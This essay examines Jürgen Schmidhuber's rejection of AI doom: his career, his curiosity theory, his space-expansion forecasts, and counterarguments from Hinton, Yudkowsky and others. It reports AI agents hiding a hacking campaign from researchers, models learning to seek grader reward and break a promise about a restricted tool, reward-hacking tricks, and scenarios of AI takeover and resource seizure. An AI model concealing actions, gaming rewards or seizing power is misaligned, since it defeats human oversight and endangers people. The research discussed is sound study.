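# Jürgen Schmidhuber's optimism about superintelligence and his rejection of AI doom

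## Who Schmidhuber is and what he claims

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born 1963) is a German computer scientist who has worked since the 1980s on artificial neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn by strengthening and weakening the connections between many simple units. He expects superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and has spent his career trying to build it. Unlike many researchers who also expect superintelligence, he does not regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He thinks such machines will follow their own interests and mostly leave people alone, and that people should worry more about what they do to each other.

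### Career and current posts

In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, Schmidhuber (2024) recalled that as a teenager in the 1970s he wanted to become a physicist like Einstein. He then decided that he could do more by building an artificial scientist much smarter than himself, which would solve the problems he could not and allow him to retire. His mother told him he was crazy, and later his fellow students did too. His speaker biography in *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), from the large machine-learning conference ICLR, still lists his main goal since the age of 15 as to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and "then retire".

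The joke also describes his research fairly well. His 1987 diploma thesis dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. As Schmidhuber (2026) explains in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, he applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself, so that the breeding procedure also evolved, as did the procedure for evolving it.

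His best-known result, long short-term memory (LSTM), is more practical. It is a type of neural network for long sequences such as speech and text, which he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. Such a network learns by passing an error signal back through the sequence, and the signal is multiplied by a factor at each step. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of the signal remains after a hundred steps, and the network cannot learn that something early in the sequence mattered. In a Tokyo keynote of October 2026, which Sakana AI (2026) published in edited form, Schmidhuber described the remedy as a unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1.0, so that the signal travels back thousands of steps unchanged. In the 2010s, large technology companies used LSTM for speech recognition and translation on billions of smartphones.

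Schmidhuber also traces much of ChatGPT to papers he wrote in 1990 and 1991. He has argued for years over credit with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have since become the most prominent scientists warning about AI. The disputes over credit and risk therefore involve some of the same people, which affects the tone of both, but who invented what has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

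Jürgen Schmidhuber has directed IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute in Lugano, since 1995, and DLD's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a biography for a Munich conference in June 2026, still names him as its scientific director. In 2021 he began to run the AI Initiative at KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. His main title there is now co-chair of the Center of Excellence for Generative AI, a post that KAUST dates to 2024. In 2014 he co-founded NNAISENSE, a company that set out to build general-purpose AI and has lately, by his own account, turned towards asset management. KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* lists him as the company's president, but the European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* calls him a former president.

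On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI made Schmidhuber its Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing positions. This is his newest appointment and the one most relevant to his views. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he will help guide a new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, whose stated objective is a compounding cycle of discoveries that improve machine intelligence. He is thus helping to build the technology he tells others not to fear, which gives him a stake in the debate over its dangers, though he also has long experience working on it.

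### The four claims

Schmidhuber has said for most of his life that superintelligence is coming. In *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*, an interview from about 2023, Kreye quotes him as having predicted since the 1970s that it could happen within his lifetime. His main argument is the price of computing, which by his rule of thumb falls tenfold every five years. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of a million in thirty years, and he expects it to do so again over the next thirty. The rule roughly fits his own estimate that computing in 1987 cost about a hundred million times what it does today, since 39 years at his rate give a factor of roughly sixty million.

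He is much vaguer about dates. When a questioner at the BBVA talk asked when AI would surpass humans in every area, he replied that it "can still take months, if not years", which rules out almost nothing. In the same talk he pointed out that no robot could do with a football what a twelve-year-old boy can. His confidence does not rest on chatbots. In The Information Bottleneck's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), a June podcast episode, he describes large language models as very good prediction machines that imitate the web, and says this is only half the problem. The missing half, in his view, is a controller that uses a model of the world to plan and act in it.

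He also claims that the machines that matter will be curious and set their own goals. His laboratory has built small systems that do this since 1990, and he likens them to babies, who learn by inventing experiments and seeing what happens. At the BBVA talk he went further and argued that an AI without the freedom to choose its own goals will never become as smart as one that has it. If he is right, developers cannot fix an AI's goals without limiting its intelligence. Many safety researchers would accept that conclusion but see it as a reason to worry about superintelligence.

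Schmidhuber predicts that machines with curiosity and goals of their own will expand into space, where nearly all the matter and energy is, and will care little about people. In a 2017 interview with BCG, the consulting firm, he compared their interest in humans to a person's interest in ants. He considers the change comparable in importance to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and says that it will transcend humankind as we know it. His optimism is partly about the universe, which is different from optimism about what happens to people.

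Finally, he holds that the dangers worth fearing come from people and their weapons. He concedes that armies are putting AI into drones and that nobody can stop them, but he worries far more about hydrogen bombs on rockets, a technology about sixty years old.

Little of this addresses the worry that most people bring to him, as one exchange from the BBVA talk shows. A man named David asked whether AI might become self-aware and escape human control. Schmidhuber answered that he did not exactly have a reassuring message but saw little reason to worry. He then explained at length why simple self-aware machines have existed since 1991, and never came back to the question of control.

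### The case he rejects

The opposing argument starts from the premise that a machine can be very capable without sharing human goals. Suppose that developers build an AI far more capable than themselves but fail to make its final goal match human interests. Whatever the goal is, the AI will do better at it with more energy, computing power and money, and will do badly if somebody switches it off or rewrites the goal halfway. An AI designed to prove theorems and an AI designed to sell shoes therefore both have a reason to gather resources and resist being stopped, though neither bears people any ill will. The thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. People also need resources and want to keep the power to switch machines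 off, so they would come into conflict with such a superintelligence and would probably lose.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a more everyday example from Hinton. Somebody tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and a moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton says a really smart one would see that nobody meant that. This danger comes from misreading an instruction, so greater intelligence may prevent it. Instrumental convergence is harder to prevent, because an AI that understands its instructions perfectly still has a reason to protect itself until it has carried them out. Hinton also makes this point. He thinks an AI whose main concern is human well-being would help, but he does not believe that current systems have that concern.

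The instrumental convergence thesis concerns an AI's reasons for acquiring resources, which other reasons can outweigh. An AI with a modest, short-term task might gain nothing from seizing a power station. Still, Schmidhuber accepts much of the argument. He expects AIs to go to space because that is where the resources are, which is an example of instrumental convergence. He disagrees with the pessimists about whether AIs seeking resources would leave the Earth and its people alone.

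### The dispute from 2023 to late 2026

This disagreement became public in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk were among the signatories, but no leading laboratory stopped. At the start of May Hinton announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, released its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Schmidhuber told journalists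 during the same weeks that there was little to fear.

By the autumn of 2026 the warnings were sharper and drew on more recent events. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Ma, the agents had been instructed to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they also learned to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. In late September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. Hinton cites the episode to illustrate his argument that, even with no bad actor involved, an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want people out of the way, and will often take control simply because that is how to get things done. The episode partly supports this, since the agents concealed their actions while pursuing a goal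 people had given them, but it doesn't show that any of them wanted to get rid of people.

After a closed briefing for US senators in September, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as regulators test medicines, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. OpenAI and SpaceX had by then backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Hinton considered this better than nothing. The same month, Bengio said in an interview that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (Asharq Al-Awsat, *‘We’re Losing Control,’ AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns*, 2026). Both men then joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion,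 as Stan reported on 28 September in *The window for action may close* (2026). By mid-October, Hinton was also one of 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

An intelligence explosion is a runaway form of the recursive self-improvement that Schmidhuber has pursued since 1987. Four days before Stan's report, he took the post at Sakana AI to help achieve such self-improvement. He and Hinton agree that machines will overtake people and form their own goals. Hinton thinks this is enough to make them dangerous, while Schmidhuber sees the danger in the people who use them.

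### Why he is not a sceptic about superintelligence

Others reject the alarm because they do not believe the forecasts behind it. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who is professor emeritus at Berkeley and now works at the French research institute Inria, told *Libération* in October 2026 that superintelligence is a science-fiction term (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). By his account, Hinton reasons that we have understood how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, can copy the result as often as we like, and will get exponential growth by pooling what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He considers the Hugging Face attack a case of bad engineering and says chemical engineers would never allow anything like it, since they do not let explosions happen to see how bad they get. He says the laboratories' appeals for a slowdown are theatre.

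Jordan's complaint about engineering practice is fair, and a person could accept it whatever they thought about superintelligence. His dismissal of Hinton's chain is weaker because he gives no reasons against the separate steps. Developers already routinely carry out one of those steps when they run many copies of a network at once and combine what the copies learn in training.

Schmidhuber cannot use this argument, because he believes in the growth that Jordan calls fiction. He argues for it from the falling price of computing and from his own work on machines that improve themselves. Rapid progress in AI, which counts against Jordan's view, is what Schmidhuber has predicted all along. But he cannot reassure a worried reader, as Jordan can, by saying that the machine will not exist, so he has to explain what goals it will have.

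## Why he expects intelligent machines to be curious

Schmidhuber expects intelligent machines to want to learn. He treats curiosity as something an engineer can define, measure and program. He set out his theory of curiosity most fully in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) and a later survey, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*.

The survey extends his comparison with babies, who soon tire both of what they already understand and of what they cannot understand at all. What they learn between these extremes will help them later, when they need food or have to get away from heat. Schmidhuber claims that one simple mechanism produces this behaviour and also drives physicists, artists and comedians.

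### The learning loop

His curious agent has the two parts he wants in an AI, a world model that predicts and a controller that acts. It stores everything it does and observes. Schmidhuber calls these data "holy" because they are the agent's only basis for knowing anything. He thinks people may store much of their experience too. By his estimate, half of a human brain's capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at 100,000 bits per second, about the rate of a reasonably sharp film.

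A learning algorithm then searches the record for regularities and improves the model. Each time the model improves, the agent gives itself an intrinsic reward, which doesn't depend on any external task. The controller uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, so it comes to favour actions that lead to further improvements. The agent then acts again, and the loop repeats with the better model.

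Schmidhuber measures improvement in bits. A model that predicts well also compresses well, because the agent can store the model and a list of its mistakes in place of the raw data. Newton's law of gravity fits into a few symbols and shortens the description of every falling apple. The agent makes compression progress when an improved model shortens its description of past observations, and the number of bits saved is its reward. In the simplest version:

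intrinsic reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to specify the model and correct its errors, so that the agent can reconstruct the history exactly. Both models have to describe the same history, including the newest observations. Otherwise the description would grow just because the agent had seen more, and learning would count as a loss.

Suppose an agent meets three streams of 1,000 bits each. The first is all zeros, which the agent can already describe in a few bits, so it has nothing to gain. The second records 1,000 coin tosses, which take 1,000 bits to describe however long the agent studies them, so it gains nothing there either. The third contains a pattern that the agent can learn. As the agent shortens its description of this stream from 1,000 bits to 800, then to 500 and finally to 300, it earns rewards of 200, 300 and 200.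 The stream is most interesting in the middle, when the agent is learning fastest. The remaining 300 bits are noise, or a pattern beyond the agent's abilities. Once the agent stops making progress, it finds this stream as boring as the zeros.

Schmidhuber's examples of boredom are a dark room and a screen full of white noise. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the noise carries the most information because every bit is a surprise, but Schmidhuber rejects that as a measure of interest. His first design, in 1990, rewarded the controller for the model's prediction errors, on the assumption that errors would lead to learning. Such an agent can get stuck in front of random noise, because its predictions keep failing. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in the predictions instead. An agent of this kind can also learn where to look. In his example, red boxes hold learnable patterns and blue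 boxes hold noise, and the controller only has to learn to open the next red box. In a 1997 version, two programs devised experiments and bet against each other on the results, so each gained by finding something the other had not learned.

The theory had less support as an account of human curiosity. *Driven by Compression Progress* relies mostly on everyday examples. People choosing a song avoid both one they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and harmony are wholly unfamiliar. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed himself grinning in the mirror each time he improved. He acknowledged that the evidence so far was partly anecdotal and proposed controlled experiments to test whether enjoyment peaks when predictions are improving fastest.

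### Why a capable machine might need curiosity

Schmidhuber expects intelligent machines in general to be curious because curiosity helps them reach their goals. An agent in an unfamiliar world does better if it can predict what its actions will do. When rewards from outside are rare, trial and error gives it almost nothing to learn from, but curiosity supplies intrinsic rewards. In experiments between 1991 and 2002, his group found that these rewards could help agents reach externally set goals substantially faster. Developers who want capable machines therefore have a reason to make them curious.

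This is a good argument for curiosity as a means, but he expects machines to pursue knowledge for its own sake. *Driven by Compression Progress* partly undermines that forecast. In it, he grants that an ideal learner could find out for itself whether curiosity was useful in its surroundings and behave accordingly. He wants designers to build curiosity in because real machines have limited computing power and could waste much of it rediscovering the idea. He also sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm and might "kill the cat". On this reasoning, a built-in drive to learn is a shortcut for machines that cannot work out what is worth knowing. A superintelligence should be better at working that out, so it could investigate whatever mattered to its goal and stop when the answer no longer made a difference.

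The theory also doesn't require an agent to care only about learning. Schmidhuber adds the intrinsic reward to an external one, which can be negative when a robot bumps into a wall or positive when it reaches a goal chosen by a teacher. He calls agents "purely creative" only if their external reward is always zero. In 2008 he considered an extreme case of such an agent, proposing curiosity as the goal of a Gödel machine, his design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change serves its goal. But how an agent with mixed rewards treats people depends on the other rewards and how much they count.

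### Yudkowsky's encryption objection

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. An audience member reporting for Discover called it "probably my favorite presentation". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, liked it less. By his later account, Schmidhuber had offered compression progress as the one utility function, or formal statement of what to maximise, that an AI needs. Science and art both help people compress what they observe, so an AI with this goal would supposedly pursue both. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber had defended curiosity as useful but made no such moral case for it.

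Yudkowsky replied in the question session that the AI could earn the reward more easily by building devices that each choose a random secret key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of bits, and then reveal the key. If a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key, the output looks like noise until the key appears, and takes about a million bits to describe. Afterwards the AI can describe it as a million zeros encrypted with that key. Even if the decryption program and the key take up 10,000 bits, the AI earns 990,000 bits of reward, and it can repeat this with a new key. It would earn far more this way than from the patterned stream above, without doing any science or making any art.

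Nothing in the formula obviously prevents this trick. The AI would not lose interest in the apparent noise, because it built the device and knows that the key is coming. Penalising computing time hardly helps. In a version Schmidhuber gives, doubling the running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit, so even if decryption took a thousand times longer than reading out the stored stream, the penalty would be about ten bits. The trick exploits limited computing power, which Schmidhuber's theory assumes agents have. A machine with unlimited computing power could try every key in advance and would gain nothing when the right one was revealed.

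Two replies have some force. The first is that developers could add external rewards for useful work, but these would then have to make the AI behave well, which curiosity was supposed to do. The second is that an AI prone to such tricks would never become powerful, because it would entertain itself and its makers would scrap it. This is plausible for an early system that finds the trick at once, but much less so for one that does useful science for years and finds the trick when it is already very capable. By then it would also have a reason to acquire more devices, and more energy and material to build them.

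### Fascinated by people, or bored by them

According to Schmidhuber's theory, a new AI should find living things and human societies absorbing because they are full of regularities it does not yet know. In a 2015 interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, he predicted that intelligent robots would be fascinated by life. But in 2017 he compared their interest in people to a person's interest in ants, and in May 2023 the *Guardian* reported that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence and have no interest in humans.

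The statements conflict only if they refer to the same period. He has at times limited the fascination to the years before AIs fully understand life, which follows from the formula. People would be like the patterned stream, which earns 700 bits and then nothing. They would keep doing new things, but new events that follow familiar patterns earn no reward. A more intelligent observer would also learn the patterns sooner. It might even lose interest before learning them all, because his agents leave a subject when they can learn something else with less effort. People would have to compete for attention with physics, the rest of nature and other AIs.

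The theory explains why an AI's interest in people should fade, but not what happens to people before and after it does. An AI that stores everything may not need living people even while they fascinate it, since it can keep looking for patterns in its records of them. Once it is bored, it has no reason to pursue people or to spare something they depend on.

Elon Musk put more weight on the period of fascination. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI to build would be a "maximally curious" one, which would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than a world without it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, objected within days that an AI could be curious about people without wanting them to do well. Biologists, for example, are curious about fruit flies, but they breed them with deformities and dissect them by the thousand.

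Schmidhuber's theory makes this worry more precise because his agents choose experiments as well as observe. A controller rewarded for finding new regularities may learn more from people in extreme conditions than from people left in peace. A patient observer might prefer to leave societies undisturbed, as an ecologist does with a forest, but that depends on what it wants to find out. Musk is right that an AI that wiped out humanity would lose a source of data, but he doesn't consider that the AI would compare humanity with whatever else it could make or study with the same resources.

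### What training has produced so far

Nobody has built a superintelligence around compression progress, so it matters whether current methods produce anything like it. Developers first train a language model to predict a fixed body of text. This gives the model something like Schmidhuber's world model, but it does not choose what to read next and gets no reward for choosing well. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where the rewards come from an external automated grader.

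The motives this creates depend on what gets rewarded. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and that patterns that were likely from the start have an advantage. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of this idea on small models. The experimenters assigned a harmless trait to some of the possible answers and varied how common it was and how closely it correlated with the quality that earned reward. The trait spread when it accompanied good answers and declined when it accompanied bad ones, closely following an equation that biologists use for natural selection. If no answer had the trait at the start, it could not spread. By this logic, curiosity would spread if it helped models earn reward and they already showed some of it.

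The best evidence so far concerns a different motive, reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether models come to aim for what the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. Usually nobody can tell, because the grader rewards what the developers intended, so both motives lead to the same behaviour. Asking the model is unreliable because it may treat the question as a test.

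The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They further trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of code while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each used a given style. If the model cares about graders, each copy should favor the style it learned graders prefer. Other pairings set graders against OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law instead of users.

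They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not complete its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

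To check the method, the researchers tried it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The difference between its copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, as it should if the method detects an interest in rewards. The o3 result is therefore fairly convincing for that training run, though it does not show that the released model behaves the same way. On 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

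Varied training may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for one kind of programming task earns reward only on that task and gets less practice as other tasks are added, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough.

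Training might reinforce curiosity in the same way, since it is usually useful to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. That would give Schmidhuber some support. But none of these studies measured curiosity, and the motive that Højmark and colleagues found depends on somebody else's approval, whereas Schmidhuber's curious agents reward themselves. If training does make models curious because curiosity earns them reward, they may explore only as long as exploring earns reward, and could lose interest in people long before understanding them.

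## Why he expects them to leave for space and ignore people

Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave the Earth because they will want energy and matter to build more and bigger AIs, and nearly all of both is elsewhere. He makes this argument in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American, and adds that space is hostile to people but suits properly designed robots. He expects AIs that improve themselves and choose their own goals to notice this and go where the resources are. In an interview the same year, he argued that agents attend mostly to others like themselves, so the AIs will be interested mainly in each other, and humans will matter to them about as much as ants matter to us.

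The energy claim is correct. Schmidhuber says the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius r of 6,400 kilometres, and by the time the light arrives it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of 150 million kilometres. The Earth's share is therefore:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that caught all of it would have roughly two billion times as much as the Earth gets. Matter is also unevenly spread. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. This is awkward for Schmidhuber, because the richest supply of matter within reach is the star that keeps people alive.

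### How far and how soon

Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that Schmidhuber, speaking at WIRED2016, predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. In 2017 he told the *Guardian* that this would take "a couple of million years", as quoted in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017). But that June he told a United Nations summit that AIs would cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, starting this century, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He used the same figure in his essay.

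Both timescales are physically possible. The far edge of the galaxy is roughly 75,000 light-years away, so reaching it in 300,000 years requires a quarter of the speed of light, and reaching it in two million years requires about 4 percent. Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel as radio signals between transmitters and receivers, but he concedes that installing these will take considerable time.

The 2050 forecast matters far more to people alive now. Going from one factory to a trillion takes forty doublings, so if the first started work in 2040, the number would have to double every three months. Exponential growth makes the forecast less absurd than it sounds, but no such factory exists, and Schmidhuber said in 2024 that AI was not working well at all in the physical world. The first factories would also presumably need mines, power stations and launch sites on Earth. So AIs would be building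 their industry among people before they had anywhere else to go, and his argument barely covers that period.

### The ant comparison

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent AIs to be indifferent to people because he thinks most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves. He told BCG in 2017 that people share goals with other people, and so can work or compete with them. He expects superintelligent AIs to be interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs.

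Frogs are interested in flies as well as in other frogs. An agent has reason to attend to anything it can use or that can get in its way, even if the two are not alike. People could get in an AI's way for as long as they could switch it off or build a rival to it, and ants have no comparable power over people. By Schmidhuber's own account of attention, that power would make people competitors.

He also told BCG that people do not kill ants just for being less clever, and that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the humans. The claim about weight was respectable at the time, and the ant biologist Bert Hölldobler had said much the same to Ask A Biologist. Estimates of the ants' total mass ran from 5 to 100 million tonnes of carbon, a common measure of the mass of living things. Many of these relied on a 1960 estimate of the world's insects that its author trusted only to within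 a factor of a hundred.

Better estimates have since lowered the figure. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, discuss a study that scaled up leaf-litter samples habitat by habitat and estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million per person. These ants contain 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth of the human total. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate the dry mass of ants in the soil, excluding those in trees, at about 25 million tonnes, with a range of 10 to 50 million. Roughly half of dry mass is carbon, so the two estimates agree closely, and even the top of the range is less than half the human figure. Schmidhuber probably overestimated by a factor of about five, but this barely weakens his argument.

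The larger problem is that we can't tell from the weight of all ants what happens to a nest when people want the land. In Stephen Hawking's example, quoted in YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018), a person in charge of a hydroelectric project bears ants no malice, but there is an anthill in the area to be flooded. Agriculture has the same effect on a larger scale. People have modified 55 percent of the world's ice-free land habitats, and Fayle and Klimes note that ants are generally more abundant in forests than in plantations.

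Ants as a group survive this treatment because they are tiny, numerous and can live in the gaps people leave. Humans are large, breed slowly and depend on farms, fresh water and a tolerable climate. This makes them more like big wild mammals, which have fared much worse than ants alongside a cleverer species. According to Popular Science's *20 quadrillion ants on Earth*, the world's ants now outweigh all its wild birds and mammals combined.

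### Yudkowsky on sunlight

Schmidhuber could answer that AIs with a whole solar system to build in will not want our land. Yudkowsky argued against this reasoning in September 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in a Dyson shell, an array of collectors that catches all its light. If the AI left a hole so that sunlight still reached the Earth, it would lose 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 from the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but being rich gives him no reason to do so.

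This contradicts Schmidhuber's forecast. He told the UN summit that nearly all sunlight is out of our reach, then added, "It's not going to stay like that". AIs can collect the light that misses the Earth without hurting anyone. But an AI that wants as much as it can get will also want the light that reaches the Earth, unless it has a reason to make an exception.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could pay for the light. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But this holds only if both continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but owners sent some to slaughter because feeding them was no longer profitable.

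He also explains why he expects some AI to want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even for a lazy AI, the easiest course might be to build a hard-working successor. These arguments don't prove that every superintelligence would want unlimited resources, but Schmidhuber can hardly object, since he expects AIs to transform the solar system and then the galaxy.

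The argument establishes only that the size of the solar system will not protect people from AIs that care nothing for them, which is a narrower claim than its title. If the AIs do care, the size hardly matters, because people need little power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

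The tiny share of resources needed to spare the Earth also supports the case that people will survive. Some readers of the LessWrong forum version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people. If sparing the Earth means giving up less than a billionth of everything, a little may be enough. One reader proposed a different analogy, in which Arnault seizes a company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it up until it earns $170 billion. The founder asks to keep receiving the $77 so he doesn't starve. Arnault would have to be more callous to refuse him than to ignore a stranger, because the founder only wants to keep what he had.

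Ryan Greenblatt quantified the idea in September 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AIs have seized power against their developers' intentions. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that they would have at least a slight motive to accept the delay. They might themselves care about people, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later.

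Greenblatt still puts the chance of human extinction after such a takeover at about 25 percent, and expects about half of all people to die. AIs might kill many people to win or keep power, and caring slightly about humans would not stop them. They might also boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and others guess very differently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so he doubts that expanding industry would kill them merely in passing. Slight concern for people may also not be enough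 to save them. One LessWrong commenter observed that an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival will not save anybody if survival requires an expensive artificial habitat.

Christiano's reply would help Schmidhuber only if he dropped the comparison with ants, because it requires AIs to care about people somewhat, and most of us would not pay anything to save an anthill. Schmidhuber has lately moved in that direction. In the 2024 BBVA talk he predicted that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation, though only specialist AI historians would want the details. In a later interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, according to VoiceRank's description, he argued that they would be motivated to protect life. That claim is much more reassuring than indifference, but AIs' interest in their origins does not establish it, since records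 could satisfy that interest.

### The Gödel machine and its many users

Even an AI that starts out caring about people might stop caring as it rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program he designed in 2003, avoids this in theory. It starts with a utility function, an initial program for pursuing it, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a mathematical proof that a change to the machine's own code would be useful according to the utility function, given the machine's limited computing resources. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher.

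The machine judges every rewrite by the values it already has. If its goal is to protect people, it will not rewrite itself to ignore them, because that would be a bad change by its current values. It keeps its initial values unless changing them would serve those values. Whoever writes the first utility function therefore has a lasting influence on what the machine becomes.

Schmidhuber does not expect this to keep people safe, because there will be many such machines with many different owners. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview, the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build general AI. A provably friendly AI is one proved in advance to act in keeping with human values. Schmidhuber answered with a passage that also appears in his 2012 paper *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*. *Catch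 Up!* replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 had examined the prospect of an intelligence explosion and how people might constrain the values of the resulting machines.

Schmidhuber wrote that all attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". Once somebody posts working code into which anyone can plug a utility function, he expects many users to give their AIs different goals, which will often partly conflict with those of humans. The laws of physics and the supply of resources will then determine which AIs multiply and become dominant. He leaves open whether somebody could build a friendly AI, but argues that nobody could prevent unfriendly ones from being built too.

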